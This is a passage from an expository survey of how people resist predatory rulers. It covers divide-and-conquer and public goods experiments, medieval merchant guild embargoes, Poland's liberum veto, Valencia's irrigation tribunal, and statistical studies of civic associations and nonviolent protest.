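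Cason and Mui suggest that rulers have reason to suppress even clubs and cafés with no political purpose, because people who meet there learn who would stand by a victim. They suggest that rulers also have reason to make private talk visible. Their examples are China's rule that microblog users must register under their real names, and disputes over whether employers may monitor what workers write about their union in company email. Tocqueville valued associations because their members learn how to act together. The experiments suggest that members also learn about each other's character, which may matter more when a ruler offers bribes.

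### Free conversation and organised groups

Participants in these experiments could only send X or Y as a message. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), the subordinates could write whatever they liked, and joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent. Most of the gain came from being able to use their own words, and less from having several chances to announce their intentions. Victims started writing sooner and wrote more vigorously, while beneficiaries more often proposed giving in.

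A victim who can only choose between X and Y can state only what he intends to do, while one who can use his own words can also explain why the beneficiary should care, or make her ashamed of taking her share. This probably explains much of the difference in results. If so, a ruler who allows petitions but bans meetings may concede little, because signing a petition conveys about as much as choosing X.

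The three players in these games were individuals, whereas the merchants and farmers in Weingast's model were groups. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, therefore replaced each player with a group that made its decisions together. Subordinates resisted and leaders robbed at the same rates as before, although one might have expected groups to resist less because other experiments had often found them more selfish than individuals. Communication between the two subordinate groups again helped to deter the leader.

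So victims who can decide as one body are still weak if the beneficiaries stand aside, and a well-organised group of beneficiaries has no more reason to help than a single beneficiary has. Contact between the two sides matters more than organisation within each. For example, a leader may find it easy to play a farmers' union and a merchants' guild off against each other if the two never speak, even if each is well organised.

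Each group in the experiment could already make decisions that bound its members. The results therefore suggest only that such internal organisation does not protect people from divide and rule, not that it is unimportant.

### Peers, judges and agreed norms

The leaders in Cason and Mui's games do nothing useful, so their subordinates would be better off without them. But the river villages needed someone to make them dig. Economists study this problem with public goods games, in which each player can pay into a project that benefits everyone but earns more by keeping his money.

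Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, ran such a game with 256 people in Zurich, mostly students, in groups of 9 to 12. Each player received 20 points a round to keep or put into a project. The experimenters multiplied the project's total by 1.5 and divided it equally among its members. If a project has five members and all of them put in everything, each ends up with 30 points. If one member keeps his 20 points while the other four put in everything, he ends up with 44.

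Half of the players could choose among four arrangements before each of 20 rounds, and they shared a project only with those who had made the same choice:

- **No punishment.** Members see what everyone contributed but can do nothing about it.
- **Peer punishment.** Any member can spend a point to take 3 points away from another.
- **Peer punishment with a norm.** Before contributing, each member also states privately how much everyone should put in, and all of them see the average. It binds nobody.
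- **An elected judge.** Members state a norm in the same way and elect one of themselves for the round. Only the judge can punish, and all members share the cost equally.

In a project of five, a member who keeps his 20 points gains 14. Five deductions, which cost him 15, make this unprofitable. Under peer punishment, somebody has to spend 5 points to impose them, and everyone would prefer that somebody else did. Under a judge, the five members split that cost, paying 1 point each. Under either system, though, each deduction destroys 4 points in all, so 13 deductions wipe out everything that five members can gain in a round by cooperating fully.

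Hardly anyone chose peer punishment without a norm. In the first round, 37 per cent of players chose no punishment, but almost all of them soon switched. From then on, about 55 per cent chose a judge and 45 per cent chose peer punishment with a norm. Groups mostly settled on different systems. In four of the eleven groups everyone chose the judge, while in six at least two thirds chose peer punishment.

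Under both arrangements, members contributed about 90 per cent of their points in the first round and nearly all of them soon afterwards. Fehr and Williams also measured efficiency, the share of the possible gain from cooperation that remains after the cost of punishment. Efficiency was about 80 per cent in the first round under a judge, but took until the fourth round to reach roughly that level under peer punishment with a norm. In an earlier ten-round experiment by Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton, efficiency under peer punishment without a norm averaged minus 5 per cent, so people were slightly worse off than if nobody had contributed or punished.

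Fehr and Ivo Schurtenberger had found in another experiment that a stated norm did not change behaviour when nobody could punish. Hobbes would have expected this, given what he wrote about covenants without the sword, but not that nearly half the players in Zurich would do so well without a sovereign.

In another treatment, Fehr and Williams removed the question about the norm. Groups that relied on peer punishment then cooperated significantly less for the first twelve rounds, while groups with a judge did a little worse for three rounds at most. In the end, about 70 per cent of players were in groups with a judge and 30 per cent were in groups with peer punishment. A central authority therefore seems most useful to people who have no other way to agree on a standard. This fits Hadfield and Weingast's argument that ordinary people can enforce rules themselves once an institution has told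 them all what counts as a breach.

Some of the judges' success also came from the players in their groups. Cooperative players were the first to move to the two arrangements that worked well, where they set a high norm of cooperation and elected judges who left generous members alone. Fehr and Williams let half of their players move freely between arrangements, then assigned the other half by copying those moves. Among the assigned players, groups with a judge still came to cooperate, but took considerably longer.

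This kind of centralisation concentrates very little power. The judge faced election every round, contributed like everyone else and paid a share of the cost of each punishment. Members who disliked a judge could leave at no cost before the next round. The judge could take points away from people but could not keep them.

### Authorities nobody chose

Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, removed the election and the right to leave. They put 240 students in Bonn into 48 groups of five for 30 rounds. Four members of each group could contribute up to 20 tokens a round. The fifth, picked at random, shared the proceeds without contributing. In half the groups the four contributors could punish each other, and in the other half only the fifth member could punish them. The experimenters kept the total cost of a punishment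 the same in both, so the groups differed only in who could punish.

They also varied the accuracy of the reports people saw of each other's contributions. The reports were always accurate in some groups, 75 per cent of the time in others, and half the time in the rest. Even at 75 per cent accuracy, if all four members contribute everything, there is about a two in three chance that a false report will make at least one of them look like a shirker.

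When the reports were always accurate, most contributions were close to the maximum of 20 tokens under both systems, and the systems did not differ significantly in contributions, punishment or efficiency. When half of the reports were false, contributions were much lower, and who did the punishing again made no significant difference.

The two systems differed only at 75 per cent accuracy. Peers punished each other heavily in the early rounds, and in the second half of the game they contributed more than people under a single authority. But the punishment had cost so much that they were not reliably better off. Fischer and colleagues found this burst of punishment hard to explain, since single authorities who saw equally poor reports did not do the same.

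Single authorities were also fairer in that they showed no tendency to punish people who had contributed *more* than the average, whereas peers sometimes did. Fischer and colleagues suggest that peers may have been taking revenge for earlier punishments, or resented generous members for making them look bad. An authority who cannot contribute has neither motive, which gives some support to Hobbes's idea that a judge should stand above the parties, although having such a judge did not raise the total gain in this experiment.

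An authority who stands above the parties may still be unfair. Andreas Nicklisch, Kristoffel Grechenig and Christian Thöni (2016) also appointed permanent authorities at random, but let the other players choose whether to live under them. Fehr and Williams report that many of these authorities punished people who had contributed more than the average, even when they could see exactly what everyone had done. When information was this clear, far fewer players chose the central authority than chose to punish each other. When information was poor, many authorities still punished people who were cooperative according to the information they had.

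Other experiments with randomly chosen authorities have also had mixed results. Fischer and colleagues note that in two of them, people cooperated more when they could all punish each other. In another, where punishing was expensive, cooperation was about equal but a single punisher wasted less. They conclude that a central system's results vary more from group to group because they depend on whether one person can and will pay for punishment. Giving one person all the power to punish is therefore riskier for a community, even if the average result is the same.

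Elected authorities are more likely to raise cooperation, and not only because voters can choose a better person. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman (2011) compared authorities whom farmers in Uganda had elected with authorities chosen by lot. Both punished in very similar ways, but people contributed more under the elected ones. People seem more willing to cooperate under an authority they regard as legitimate. That would help explain why the Zurich judges did so well and the Bonn authorities did no better than peers, although the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

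### Stakes, time and fixed roles

Cason and Mui's American participants typically earned between $25 and $40, so an act of resistance cost them roughly ten cents. A leader could not arrest anyone, and a victim who resisted alone lost 1 unit out of 2. People who face prison would need much more confidence in each other before they acted, but they may also be angrier than a student who has lost 60 cents. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger, so researchers have had to look for evidence in real protests.

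The sessions lasted between about one and three hours, which is long enough for people to learn a game but not for an official to become indispensable in the way Michels described. The Zurich judges had no time to build a staff or gain knowledge the voters lacked, and nobody paid anything to replace them. An elected judge who had held office for ten years, and whose friends ran the elections, might behave quite differently.

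In Cason and Mui's experiment, leaders kept their position no matter how often their subordinates defeated them. A leader who met joint resistance lost his income for one round, whereas in Weingast's model he would have lost office. This made resistance less rewarding than it can be in real life. But the experiment also removed some dangers that real subordinates face. A leader could not use what he stole to hire guards, so he was no stronger in round 50 than in round 1. A subordinate who helped defeat him also could not take his place and rob the others.

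The experimenters also separated two powers that rulers usually hold together. Cason and Mui's leaders could rob people but could offer them only a share of the loot. The authorities in Zurich and Bonn could make people contribute but could not take the proceeds for themselves. Olson's stationary bandit and the water lord can both make people contribute and take from them. None of the players had to decide whether to resist a man whose work they needed, which is the villagers' hardest decision.

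## Historical cases: merchant guilds, the Polish parliament and Valencia's irrigators

Medieval merchants trading abroad often depended on the local ruler to protect them from thieves, mobs and crooked officials, but that ruler could also seize their goods or let others take them. In about 1241, a dispute over an unpaid loan in Boston, England, ended with English merchants beating and robbing the Flemings there. Edward I admitted in 1283 that such insecurity was keeping foreign merchants out of England.

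Merchants formed guilds partly to deal with this danger. The nobles of Poland-Lithuania guarded against their king by letting any deputy veto the work of parliament. The farmers around Valencia shared a river by governing their own canals, with a common court to settle disputes.

### Why a ruler can afford to rob one merchant

Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast modelled the merchants' problem in 1994, and Greif set it out again in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (2006). Unlike the ruler in Weingast's other game, who faces two groups of subjects, the ruler in this model faces many separate visiting merchants, who can punish him only by no longer coming.

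Suppose 1,000 merchants visit a city every year and do a million marks of trade. The city takes 10 per cent in tax and spends half of that on protecting them, which leaves it 50,000 marks. Suppose also that 1,000 is the efficient number of merchants, the one at which total trade is largest. If one merchant stays away, trade falls by only 1 mark a year, because the others already bring nearly everything that buyers want. If ten stay away, it falls by 100.

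The city saves 50 marks by leaving one merchant unprotected. If he never returns, it loses a twentieth of a mark in profit each year. If nine friends leave with him, it loses 5 marks a year. A ruler who gives each year's income nine tenths of the weight of the year before would value that permanent loss at 45 marks, so cheating still pays. But if all 1,000 merchants leave, the city loses 50,000 marks a year, and even cheating all of them would save only 50,000 once.

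In a small port, each merchant's trade is valuable enough to the ruler that the merchant can protect himself by threatening to leave. That protection weakens as the port grows. A ruler's promise that was believable when trade was small can therefore lose credibility as trade flourishes.

A joint boycott needs somebody to find out what happened, decide whether it broke the agreement and tell everyone to stay away. Merchants must also resist the temptation to keep trading. As others leave, each merchant who remains becomes more valuable to the city, which then has good reason to treat him well. In the example, up to 941 merchants could trade safely during an embargo, each relying only on his own threat to leave, and the city would keep more than 99 per cent of its trade. With that many merchants still trading, the boycott would make it unprofitable to cheat a handful of merchants, but cheating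 a hundred would still be profitable.

Greif concludes that the guild needed power over its own members. Many guilds had this power because their home towns gave them exclusive rights to sell there or freedom from tolls, and a disobedient member could lose these privileges. Flemish rules of 1240 barred anyone who defied the guild from selling, lodging or eating with the other merchants.

A ruler could therefore gain by helping foreign merchants organise against him, much as Myerson's contender for power gains from a council that can depose him. Rulers did let foreign merchants hold assemblies, elect consuls and sit on juries when one of their own was on trial. Greif thinks rulers would be unlikely to have allowed this if guilds had existed only to extract money from them.

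### How the embargoes went

Greif's best evidence comes from the German merchants in Bruges. In 1280 they and most other foreign merchants moved their business to nearby Aardenburg to protest ill-treatment. Two years later Bruges made a new agreement, which it kept with the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but broke with the Germans. The Germans' office in Bruges could give orders only to merchants who were there and could not punish anyone in his home town.

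The German towns then began to act together. When Bremen refused to join an embargo on Norway in 1284, the other towns shut its merchants out of their offices abroad. In 1307 the Germans left Bruges without the other foreigners, and this time Bruges kept the resulting agreement for about fifty years. The association of towns, known as the Hansa, took control of the Bruges office in 1356.

The table combines Greif's cases with later ones from von der Fehr and Harbord's *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (2018).

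| Target | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sicily, about 1050 | Jewish traders, who sent their goods to Tunisia instead | The ruler dropped an extra tariff after a year |
| Bruges, 1280–82 | Most foreign merchants | New agreement, which Bruges broke with the Germans |
| Norway, 1284 | German towns except Bremen | Norway made amends after a famine |
| Bruges, 1307–09 | Germans only | Bruges respected their rights for about fifty years |
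| Tabriz, 1340–44 | Genoa | The ruler promised compensation and safety, but did not protect those who returned |
| Flanders, 1358–60 | The Hansa, with some smuggling | Bruges came to terms and paid compensation |
| Flanders, 1388–92 | The Hansa except the Prussian towns | The Hansa won 11,100 pounds but gave up many demands |
| England, 1435–36 | The Hansa, though Cologne and others ignored it | The Hansa's envoy gave way on a main point |
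| Low Countries, 1438–41 | The towns around Lübeck, without the Prussians | The towns around Lübeck capitulated |
| Flanders, 1451 | The Hansa, against Prussian and Cologne opposition | The Hansa narrowed the embargo |

Norway was an unusually easy target because it needed imported grain and the German towns could post ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. Genoa faced a different limit in Tabriz, on the route from the Black Sea to Persia. It could make the ruler want the merchants back, but when they came, robbers took goods worth 200,000 lire and killed many of them. A later ruler invited them to return but could not offer the guarantees they wanted.

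Genoa certainly policed its own merchants. In 1343 a merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill in the Pamir mountains on his way to China and went home by the shortest road, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to the city's board of overseas trade. The board excused Gentile because illness had forced him to take that route and he had carried no merchandise.

### The case that guilds served themselves

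Dessí and Ogilvie (2003), in *Social Capital and Collusion*, object that most merchant guilds had nothing to do with foreign rulers. They were associations of one town's traders, whose own ruler had granted them a monopoly. A longer version of the paper gives the example of Paris, the largest city in Europe, whose merchant guild mainly supplied the city itself. Guilds that did operate abroad usually grew out of these local bodies.

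Guilds also caused some of the violence they were supposed to protect people from. Rival guilds fought one another in foreign ports, and local guilds attacked visitors who seemed to threaten their privileges. Their rivalry weakened boycotts too. When Pisa's merchants stopped trading with Sicily in 1137 because its ruler had confiscated their goods, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. Greif's model has a single guild that can speak for all the merchants, but most large trading centres had at least half a dozen foreign ones.

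Dessí and Ogilvie explain guilds as a way to collect taxes. Suppose a monopoly of a town's trade yields 100 marks in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and the two are equally common. The tax collector knows which kind of year it has been but the ruler doesn't, so the collector always reports a bad year, hands over 40 marks and keeps the other 60 in good years. A guild can instead pay 30 marks in advance and 40 at the end of every year, which gives the ruler the full average of 70. In return, the ruler lets the guild keep everyone else out of the trade, since competition would destroy the profit that pays him. A guild that had driven out its possible replacements could bargain for a share of the money.

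In this account, tax collectors could not offer the same terms because they were too poor to pay in advance. Dessí later found this unconvincing, since several tax collectors could have pooled their money as merchants did. Dessí and Piccolo (2015), in *Merchant Guilds, Taxation and Social Capital*, rely more on the waste involved in collecting tolls at every market, port and river crossing. They also judge the guilds less harshly. In their model, consumers usually pay the same price under a guild as under a tax collector, who would also push the price up to the monopoly level, but merchants left outside the guild do worse than its members. Guilds often admitted only citizens, and in the late thirteenth century about two thirds of Londoners and more than three quarters of the people of Exeter were not citizens.

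The two theories predict that guilds would decline at different times. If guilds existed to provide security, they should have faded once states could protect merchants. Dessí and Ogilvie point out that most European rulers could do so by about 1550, yet guilds survived in France, Spain, Austria, Germany and Italy for another two centuries or more. Guilds declined early in England and the Netherlands, where governments had found better ways to tax and borrow.

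Competition between cities probably mattered as well, because visiting merchants have less need to organise when rulers compete for their trade. Bruges had few rivals nearby until the fairs at Antwerp and Bergen-op-Zoom grew up, after which a merchant with a grievance could take his business there. Amsterdam became the greatest trading city in Europe while barring merchant guilds.

### What held a boycott together

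Von der Fehr and Harbord accept that boycotts protected merchants but doubt that guilds enforced them by threatening their own members. Bremen was the only town the Hansa expelled for refusing to join an embargo, and its merchants traded successfully on their own for the next 74 years. When the Prussian towns stayed out of the embargo of 1388, the Hansa chose not to expel them.

Their explanation is that guilds demanded compensation. A city under embargo can recover all its trade by paying the merchants it wronged. If it plans to do this soon, it gains more by cheating a merchant who breaks the embargo than by protecting him, because it will not need his trade for long. He can foresee this, so he stays at home, even though nobody in the guild threatens him and he will get none of the compensation. The compensation has to exceed what the city gained from the original wrong but cost it less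 than losing the trade would. The range of workable sums is narrower if many merchants break the embargo together, because the city could do quite well from their trade alone.

Guilds demanded compensation and often got it. Bruges made ten recorded payments to German merchants between 1360 and 1498, ranging from 107 pounds for damage in a hostel to 18,000 pounds in a case involving piracy. The city paid some of these without anyone having to leave.

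Contrary to the theory, cities seem to have courted embargo-breakers rather than cheated them. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges in 1358. The Prussians kept trading in Flanders throughout the embargo of 1388, which they are unlikely to have done if they had expected the Flemings to rob them. Demands for compensation probably shortened disputes by giving both sides a sum to settle on, but they did not remove the temptation to make a separate deal.

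The rarity of expulsions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. In 1358 the Hansa warned that any town that broke the embargo would permanently lose its membership. Cologne turned down Bruges's offer, and in the same year Bremen asked for readmission. Membership was apparently worth more than it had been in 1284. By the 1430s, though, several towns were ignoring embargoes that did not suit them.

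Organised merchants won concessions that a single merchant could not have won, and the difference in how Bruges behaved after 1280 and after 1307 suggests that how well they were organised mattered. Nobody has shown that guilds made trade safer overall. Genoa's trade with North Africa more than doubled after a treaty of 1161 promised its merchants security, but the treaty also cut customs duties and the ruler was Genoa's ally. The great majority of guilds were local, and taxation and monopoly explain them better. Dessí and Piccolo see this as compatible with the role of guilds abroad, since a local guild that could discipline its members at home was well placed to organise them abroad.

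If Greif is right about how guilds disciplined their members, the two sides of the argument are closely connected. A guild could punish a member for breaking a boycott because he had a share in its home monopoly to lose. On this account, restraining a foreign prince depended partly on a monopoly that made townspeople pay high prices and kept other traders out. This is a commercial example of the difficulty Levy raises about intermediate bodies.

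### One deputy's veto in Poland-Lithuania

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, founded in 1569, gave its individual members far more power than a guild did. Its nobles, somewhat under a tenth of the population, elected the king and sent deputies to a parliament, the Sejm, that normally met for six weeks every two years. Local assemblies chose the deputies and gave them instructions, as Bookchin later recommended. The Sejm decided by general consent, which for decades meant in practice that the majority argued with objectors, or bought them off, until they fell silent.

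In 1652 Władysław Siciński, a Lithuanian deputy in the Sejm, the Polish parliament, objected to prolonging the session and left. The other deputies reluctantly accepted that his protest had ended it. Many people thought he had acted for Janusz Radziwiłł, a great landowner who was at odds with the king. After this precedent any deputy could use the *liberum veto*, or free veto, to end a session. Because the Sejm treated all the laws of a session as one package, the veto also cancelled everything the deputies had already agreed. In 1688 a session collapsed before the deputies had even elected a speaker.

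By one common count, the Sejm held about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no laws. Some of those failures came before 1652, but the problem grew much worse in the eighteenth century. During Augustus III's thirty-year reign, only one Sejm, in 1736, passed any laws.

The veto made it cheap to block a law. Someone who wanted to do so had to win over only one of about 180 deputies, and could choose whoever asked for the least, whereas majority rule would have required about ninety. Great landowning families used poor nobles who depended on them to wreck sessions that might help a rival family. France, Prussia and Russia paid for vetoes too. When the Sejm of 1744 was considering a larger army, a deputy named Wilczewski showed the chamber money that he said was a Prussian bribe. That session also ended without a law. Although every deputy had the same formal power, most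 of the real power belonged to those who could afford to hire deputies.

The nobles could legally get round the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn and often armed league with a stated purpose. A Sejm that met under a confederation decided by majority, which sometimes let the country act in an emergency. In 1655, after much of the nobility had surrendered to a Swedish invasion, a confederation helped to rally resistance.

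But anyone with enough soldiers behind him could also use a confederation to get around the veto. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to take almost a third of the Commonwealth, and they wanted the Sejm's approval. Deputies had used the veto for a century to block taxes and regiments, but Adam Poniński, a deputy in Russian pay, had the session of 1773 run as a confederation so that no single deputy could veto the treaty. One deputy, Tadeusz Rejtan, lay down in a doorway in protest, but the Sejm approved the treaty.

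Two more partitions, in 1793 and 1795, left nothing of the Commonwealth, and historians have argued ever since about how far the veto was to blame. In 1879, Michał Bobrzyński blamed the Poles for failing to build a strong government. The size of the armies supports his case. In the mid-eighteenth century the Commonwealth kept fewer than 20,000 soldiers, while Prussia, which had far fewer people, kept well over 100,000. Tadeusz Korzon replied that the country had been recovering in its last decades and that its neighbours destroyed it.

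The order of events gives Korzon some support. Russia and Prussia agreed in 1764 to preserve the Polish constitution, and in 1768 Russia forced the Sejm to guarantee the veto. A confederated Sejm finally abolished it in the constitution of 3 May 1791, but by then the nobles needed an army to defend the reform, and Russia invaded a year later. The veto had kept the Commonwealth too weak to resist its neighbours and had given them an inexpensive way to keep it weak. But the veto did not make them want its land, and other weak states survived between strong ones.

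The veto's defenders mainly feared an absolute king, and Poland never got one. An elected monarchy and a powerful nobility might have prevented that even without the veto. England's Parliament restrained its kings while deciding by majority vote.

### Canals and a court in Valencia

The farmers around Valencia have a say in how they share their water, but none of them can stop the others from acting. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom described their system in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Eighty-four farmers who used two connected canals met in a monastery in 1435 to write down their rules. Farmers had probably shared the river Turia in a similar way for centuries before that, and they still did when Ostrom wrote.

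On each canal, the farmers take water in a fixed order. When a farmer's turn comes, he may use as much as he needs but must not waste any, and if he is not ready to open his gate, he must wait for the next round. This makes cheating easy to see, because the next farmer is already waiting at his own gate and loses out if his neighbour takes too long. The canal also has guards.

The farmers on each canal elect an officer called a syndic, who must farm land there himself. On Thursday mornings the syndics sit outside a door of the cathedral as the Water Tribunal. There are no lawyers. The presiding syndic questions both sides in front of a crowd, and the court decides on the spot, using the rules of the canal where the dispute arose. The syndic of that canal takes no part in the decision, so the syndics judge cases from one another's canals without the higher judge that Hobbes thought every judge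 would need.

The syndics also meet to settle matters that affect the whole river, such as when to start the stricter rules for low water. This is nested governance, as in the league of river villages.

Ostrom used fifteenth-century records from Castellón, farther up the coast, to estimate how often irrigators broke such rules. Recorded offences came to fewer than one per hundred opportunities, though guards must have missed some. Most fines were small. Ostrom thought people would keep a rule if they saw most others keeping it. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and shows everyone else that somebody is watching.

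She compared Valencia with other arrangements that had lasted for generations, including Swiss mountain pastures and Japanese village forests, and found eight conditions that they tended to share. She called them design principles, and writers on AI governance have since borrowed them:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who take more also contribute more.
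3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The people who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, users organise these tasks in several layers.

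Ostrom did not claim that a community must meet all eight of her design principles. The principles are also conditions for a group's survival, and a group can survive without benefiting anyone outside it. The Hansa had clear membership, its own courts, penalties for offenders, privileges from outside rulers and several layers of organisation, and it used them to crush competing traders.

The seventh condition makes it harder to argue that such groups can restrain a ruler. James I of Aragon confirmed the irrigators' customs after he conquered Valencia in 1238. The irrigators could govern their canals well, but they could not have forced him to confirm those customs. Merchants could take their goods elsewhere if a ruler mistreated them, but farmers could not move their fields.

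### Cases that nobody recorded

Ostrom chose Valencia because its institutions had survived. If farmers in a hundred other valleys had used the same rules and failed, studying the survivors would not reveal it. She partly addressed this by also studying failures, such as overcrowded fisheries in Turkey and an irrigation project in Sri Lanka, and found that they met fewer of her conditions. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found fairly good support for the principles. But researchers can more easily study a community that still exists than one that broke up before anybody wrote about it.

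The guild records have a different gap. Chroniclers wrote about riots, embargoes and famines, but had less reason to write about merchants whom a ruler treated decently for years without a guild, or merchants who never set out because they did not trust him. Without records of these cases, it is hard to say how much difference a guild made.

Writers usually pick Poland as an example of a unanimity rule because it failed. The Dutch Republic coped with a similar rule, perhaps because Holland could make the other provinces pay their share, which no Polish province could do. A country may therefore survive such a rule when one member is strong enough to break it, though power in that country is not very dispersed.

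## Statistical studies of associations, protest movements and regimes

Researchers can partly avoid the problem of unrecorded cases by counting every case of a given kind, including those nobody found interesting at the time. They have done this for towns, protest campaigns, dictatorships and systems of local government, but their results depend on how well they can rule out other explanations.

### Clubs and government in Italy and Germany

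In 1970, Italy's national government began handing responsibility for planning, public works and economic development to new elected regional governments, according to The New Republic's *Making Regions Work*. This gave Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, something close to an experiment. He, Robert Leonardi and Raffaella Nanetti followed the regional governments for two decades. They interviewed councillors and community leaders, commissioned national surveys and tested how each government answered citizens' inquiries, according to Position Papers' *Italy’s disengaged Catholics* (2021). Among other measures, they also recorded whether each government passed its budget on time and how much day care it provided.

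In *Making Democracy Work* (1993), Putnam reported that Italian regional governments that did well on one measure usually did well on the others, and that the better ones were mostly in the north and centre. People there also joined more associations and took part more in public life. According to a summary by RUSI, a British security think tank, Putnam's explanation is that citizens with such networks expect good services and can demand them together, and leaders respond. People in the south had no such means of coordinating their demands.

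The north is also richer than the south and has a different history, and twenty regions are too few to separate these influences with any confidence. The link between civic life and good government remains after adjusting for the strength of the Communist Party in each region. But Solt (2004), in *Civics or Structure?*, reanalysed Putnam's data and found little sign that social engagement and political participation reinforce each other as Putnam thought. If they don't, a region that subsidises choirs may see no political benefit.

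Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, studied the link between clubs and Nazi Party membership in Weimar Germany, a democracy that failed. They counted 22,127 clubs in 229 towns and cities, using town directories from the 1920s that they obtained from local archives. Nearly half were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs or societies of animal breeders. They matched the towns to a random sample of Nazi Party membership cards. Between 1925 and January 1933, about 35 in every 1,000 inhabitants joined the party in towns with an above-median number of clubs per head, compared with about 28 in the other towns.

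Town size, religion and class do not explain this difference. The link between clubs and recruitment became somewhat stronger when Satyanath and colleagues accounted for these factors. They estimated that the party gained members at least 15 per cent faster in towns with one standard deviation more clubs per head (roughly the typical distance between a town and the average). Chess, hiking and music clubs predicted recruitment nearly as well as military associations did. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg who belonged to two gymnastics clubs, joined the party in 1929 and used his position in the clubs to recruit many new members.

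Some unmeasured factor may have given certain towns both more clubs and more sympathy for the Nazis. To address this, Satyanath and colleagues used the number of gymnasts and choral singers in the 1860s, who were mostly liberal nationalists, to predict where clubs would be common in the 1920s. The Nazi party recruited faster in towns that had had more of them. This is good evidence only if the early clubs affected recruitment solely through the later ones, which is plausible but impossible to prove. When the researchers compared only towns within the same state, their main estimate fell by about half, and the estimate based on the 1860s data was no longer statistically significant.

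The effect of clubs also varied with the stability of state government. Satyanath and colleagues measured stability by how long each state's longest-serving government and party held office, and by the share of time that at least one of the three main democratic parties was in power. Prussia was one of the most stable states, but they treated it separately because it contained about half of the towns.

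| Location of towns | Number of towns | Nazi recruitment where clubs were one standard deviation denser |
|---|---|---|
| Less stable states | 58 | Faster by 0.44 standard deviations |
| Prussia | 119 | Faster by 0.14, which could be chance |
| More stable states outside Prussia | 48 | No real difference (−0.02) |

A coalition of the three democratic parties governed Prussia from 1919 to 1932. Its interior ministry cracked down on paramilitary groups of the left and right, banned political uniforms in public and barred Hitler from speaking for long periods. People in stable states like Prussia may have had more reason to trust democracy, or the Nazis may have had fewer chances to exploit the clubs. However, the groups of towns are small, and differences in stability between states did not arise by chance. Prussia's protection also depended on who controlled its government. In July 1932 Germany's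 increasingly right-wing national government removed the Prussian ministers in a coup.

These results contradict an older theory that Hitler's followers were mainly isolated people who belonged to no groups. They are weaker evidence against Tocqueville's argument that associations help citizens resist the state, because the Nazis did not yet control the state. But they undermine the hope that the habit of joining associations makes people democrats. Tocqueville himself warned that freedom of association could become "a cause of destruction" in some nations.

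The Communists tended to win fewer votes where clubs were denser, and a rival far-right party gained nothing from them. The early Nazi Party was well placed to use clubs because they were mainly middle-class and the party drew heavily on the middle class. Satyanath and colleagues also cite the sociologist Dylan Riley, who argued from evidence on twenty Italian regions that associations had fostered fascism there too. The networks that Putnam credited with good government in the 1980s may therefore have helped Mussolini sixty years earlier. Another scholar studied election results and found that Italian civic life had held fascism back, but only in some elections.

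### Mass protest and the 3.5 per cent figure

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist now at Harvard, and Maria Stephan, then at the US State Department, studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or liberate a territory, as Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance* describes. Their main result was that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones, according to the encyclopedia entry *Erica Chenoweth*.

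According to Harvard Kennedy School, their explanation is that successful campaigns bring in many kinds of people and persuade some of the regime's supporters to change sides. In Weingast's game, this would mean the merchants helping the farmers.

But movements choose their methods, and if people take up arms mainly where the police shoot at every march, violent campaigns will fail more often even if violence makes no difference. The count also depends on which campaigns researchers know about and how they classify them. According to the encyclopedia entry *3.5% rule*, the political scientist Alexei Anisin objected that the data leave out failed nonviolent uprisings. Small peaceful protests that police quickly break up are especially easy to miss compared with small guerrilla wars, which tend to leave a record.

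Chenoweth also noticed that no government in the data had withstood a campaign that brought out 3.5 per cent of the population at its peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. Activists adopted the figure as a target, and *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (Harvard Magazine, 2025) quotes an organiser who said it had become "kind of a golden rule".

In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) treats the 3.5 per cent rule as a description of past movements that may not hold for future ones. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5 per cent.

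Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) asks when so many people would be able to protest peacefully at all. They may be able to do so mainly where the government has already lost the will to stop them. People are also more willing to join when they expect to win, like the villages that would refuse the levy if they thought enough others would. A huge crowd may therefore result from approaching victory as well as cause it.

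Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports Chenoweth's finding that they succeeded more than half the time on average between 1940 and 2010, but much less often between 2010 and 2016. In later figures from Chenoweth, the success rate fell from over 65 per cent in the 1990s to 34 per cent after 2010. Chenoweth did not attribute the decline to greater brutality. Between 1955 and 2013, mass killings occurred in 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns, compared with 68 per cent of violent ones, and such killings had become less frequent.

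In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether this decline was more than chance. They used a newer dataset of campaigns with at least 1,000 participants and kept those that demanded more democracy, whether or not they involved violence. For each undemocratic country and each year from 1900 to 2019, they estimated how much a campaign in that year or the previous two raised the chance of a transition to democracy. They allowed for the country's income, its population and how long it had been undemocratic.

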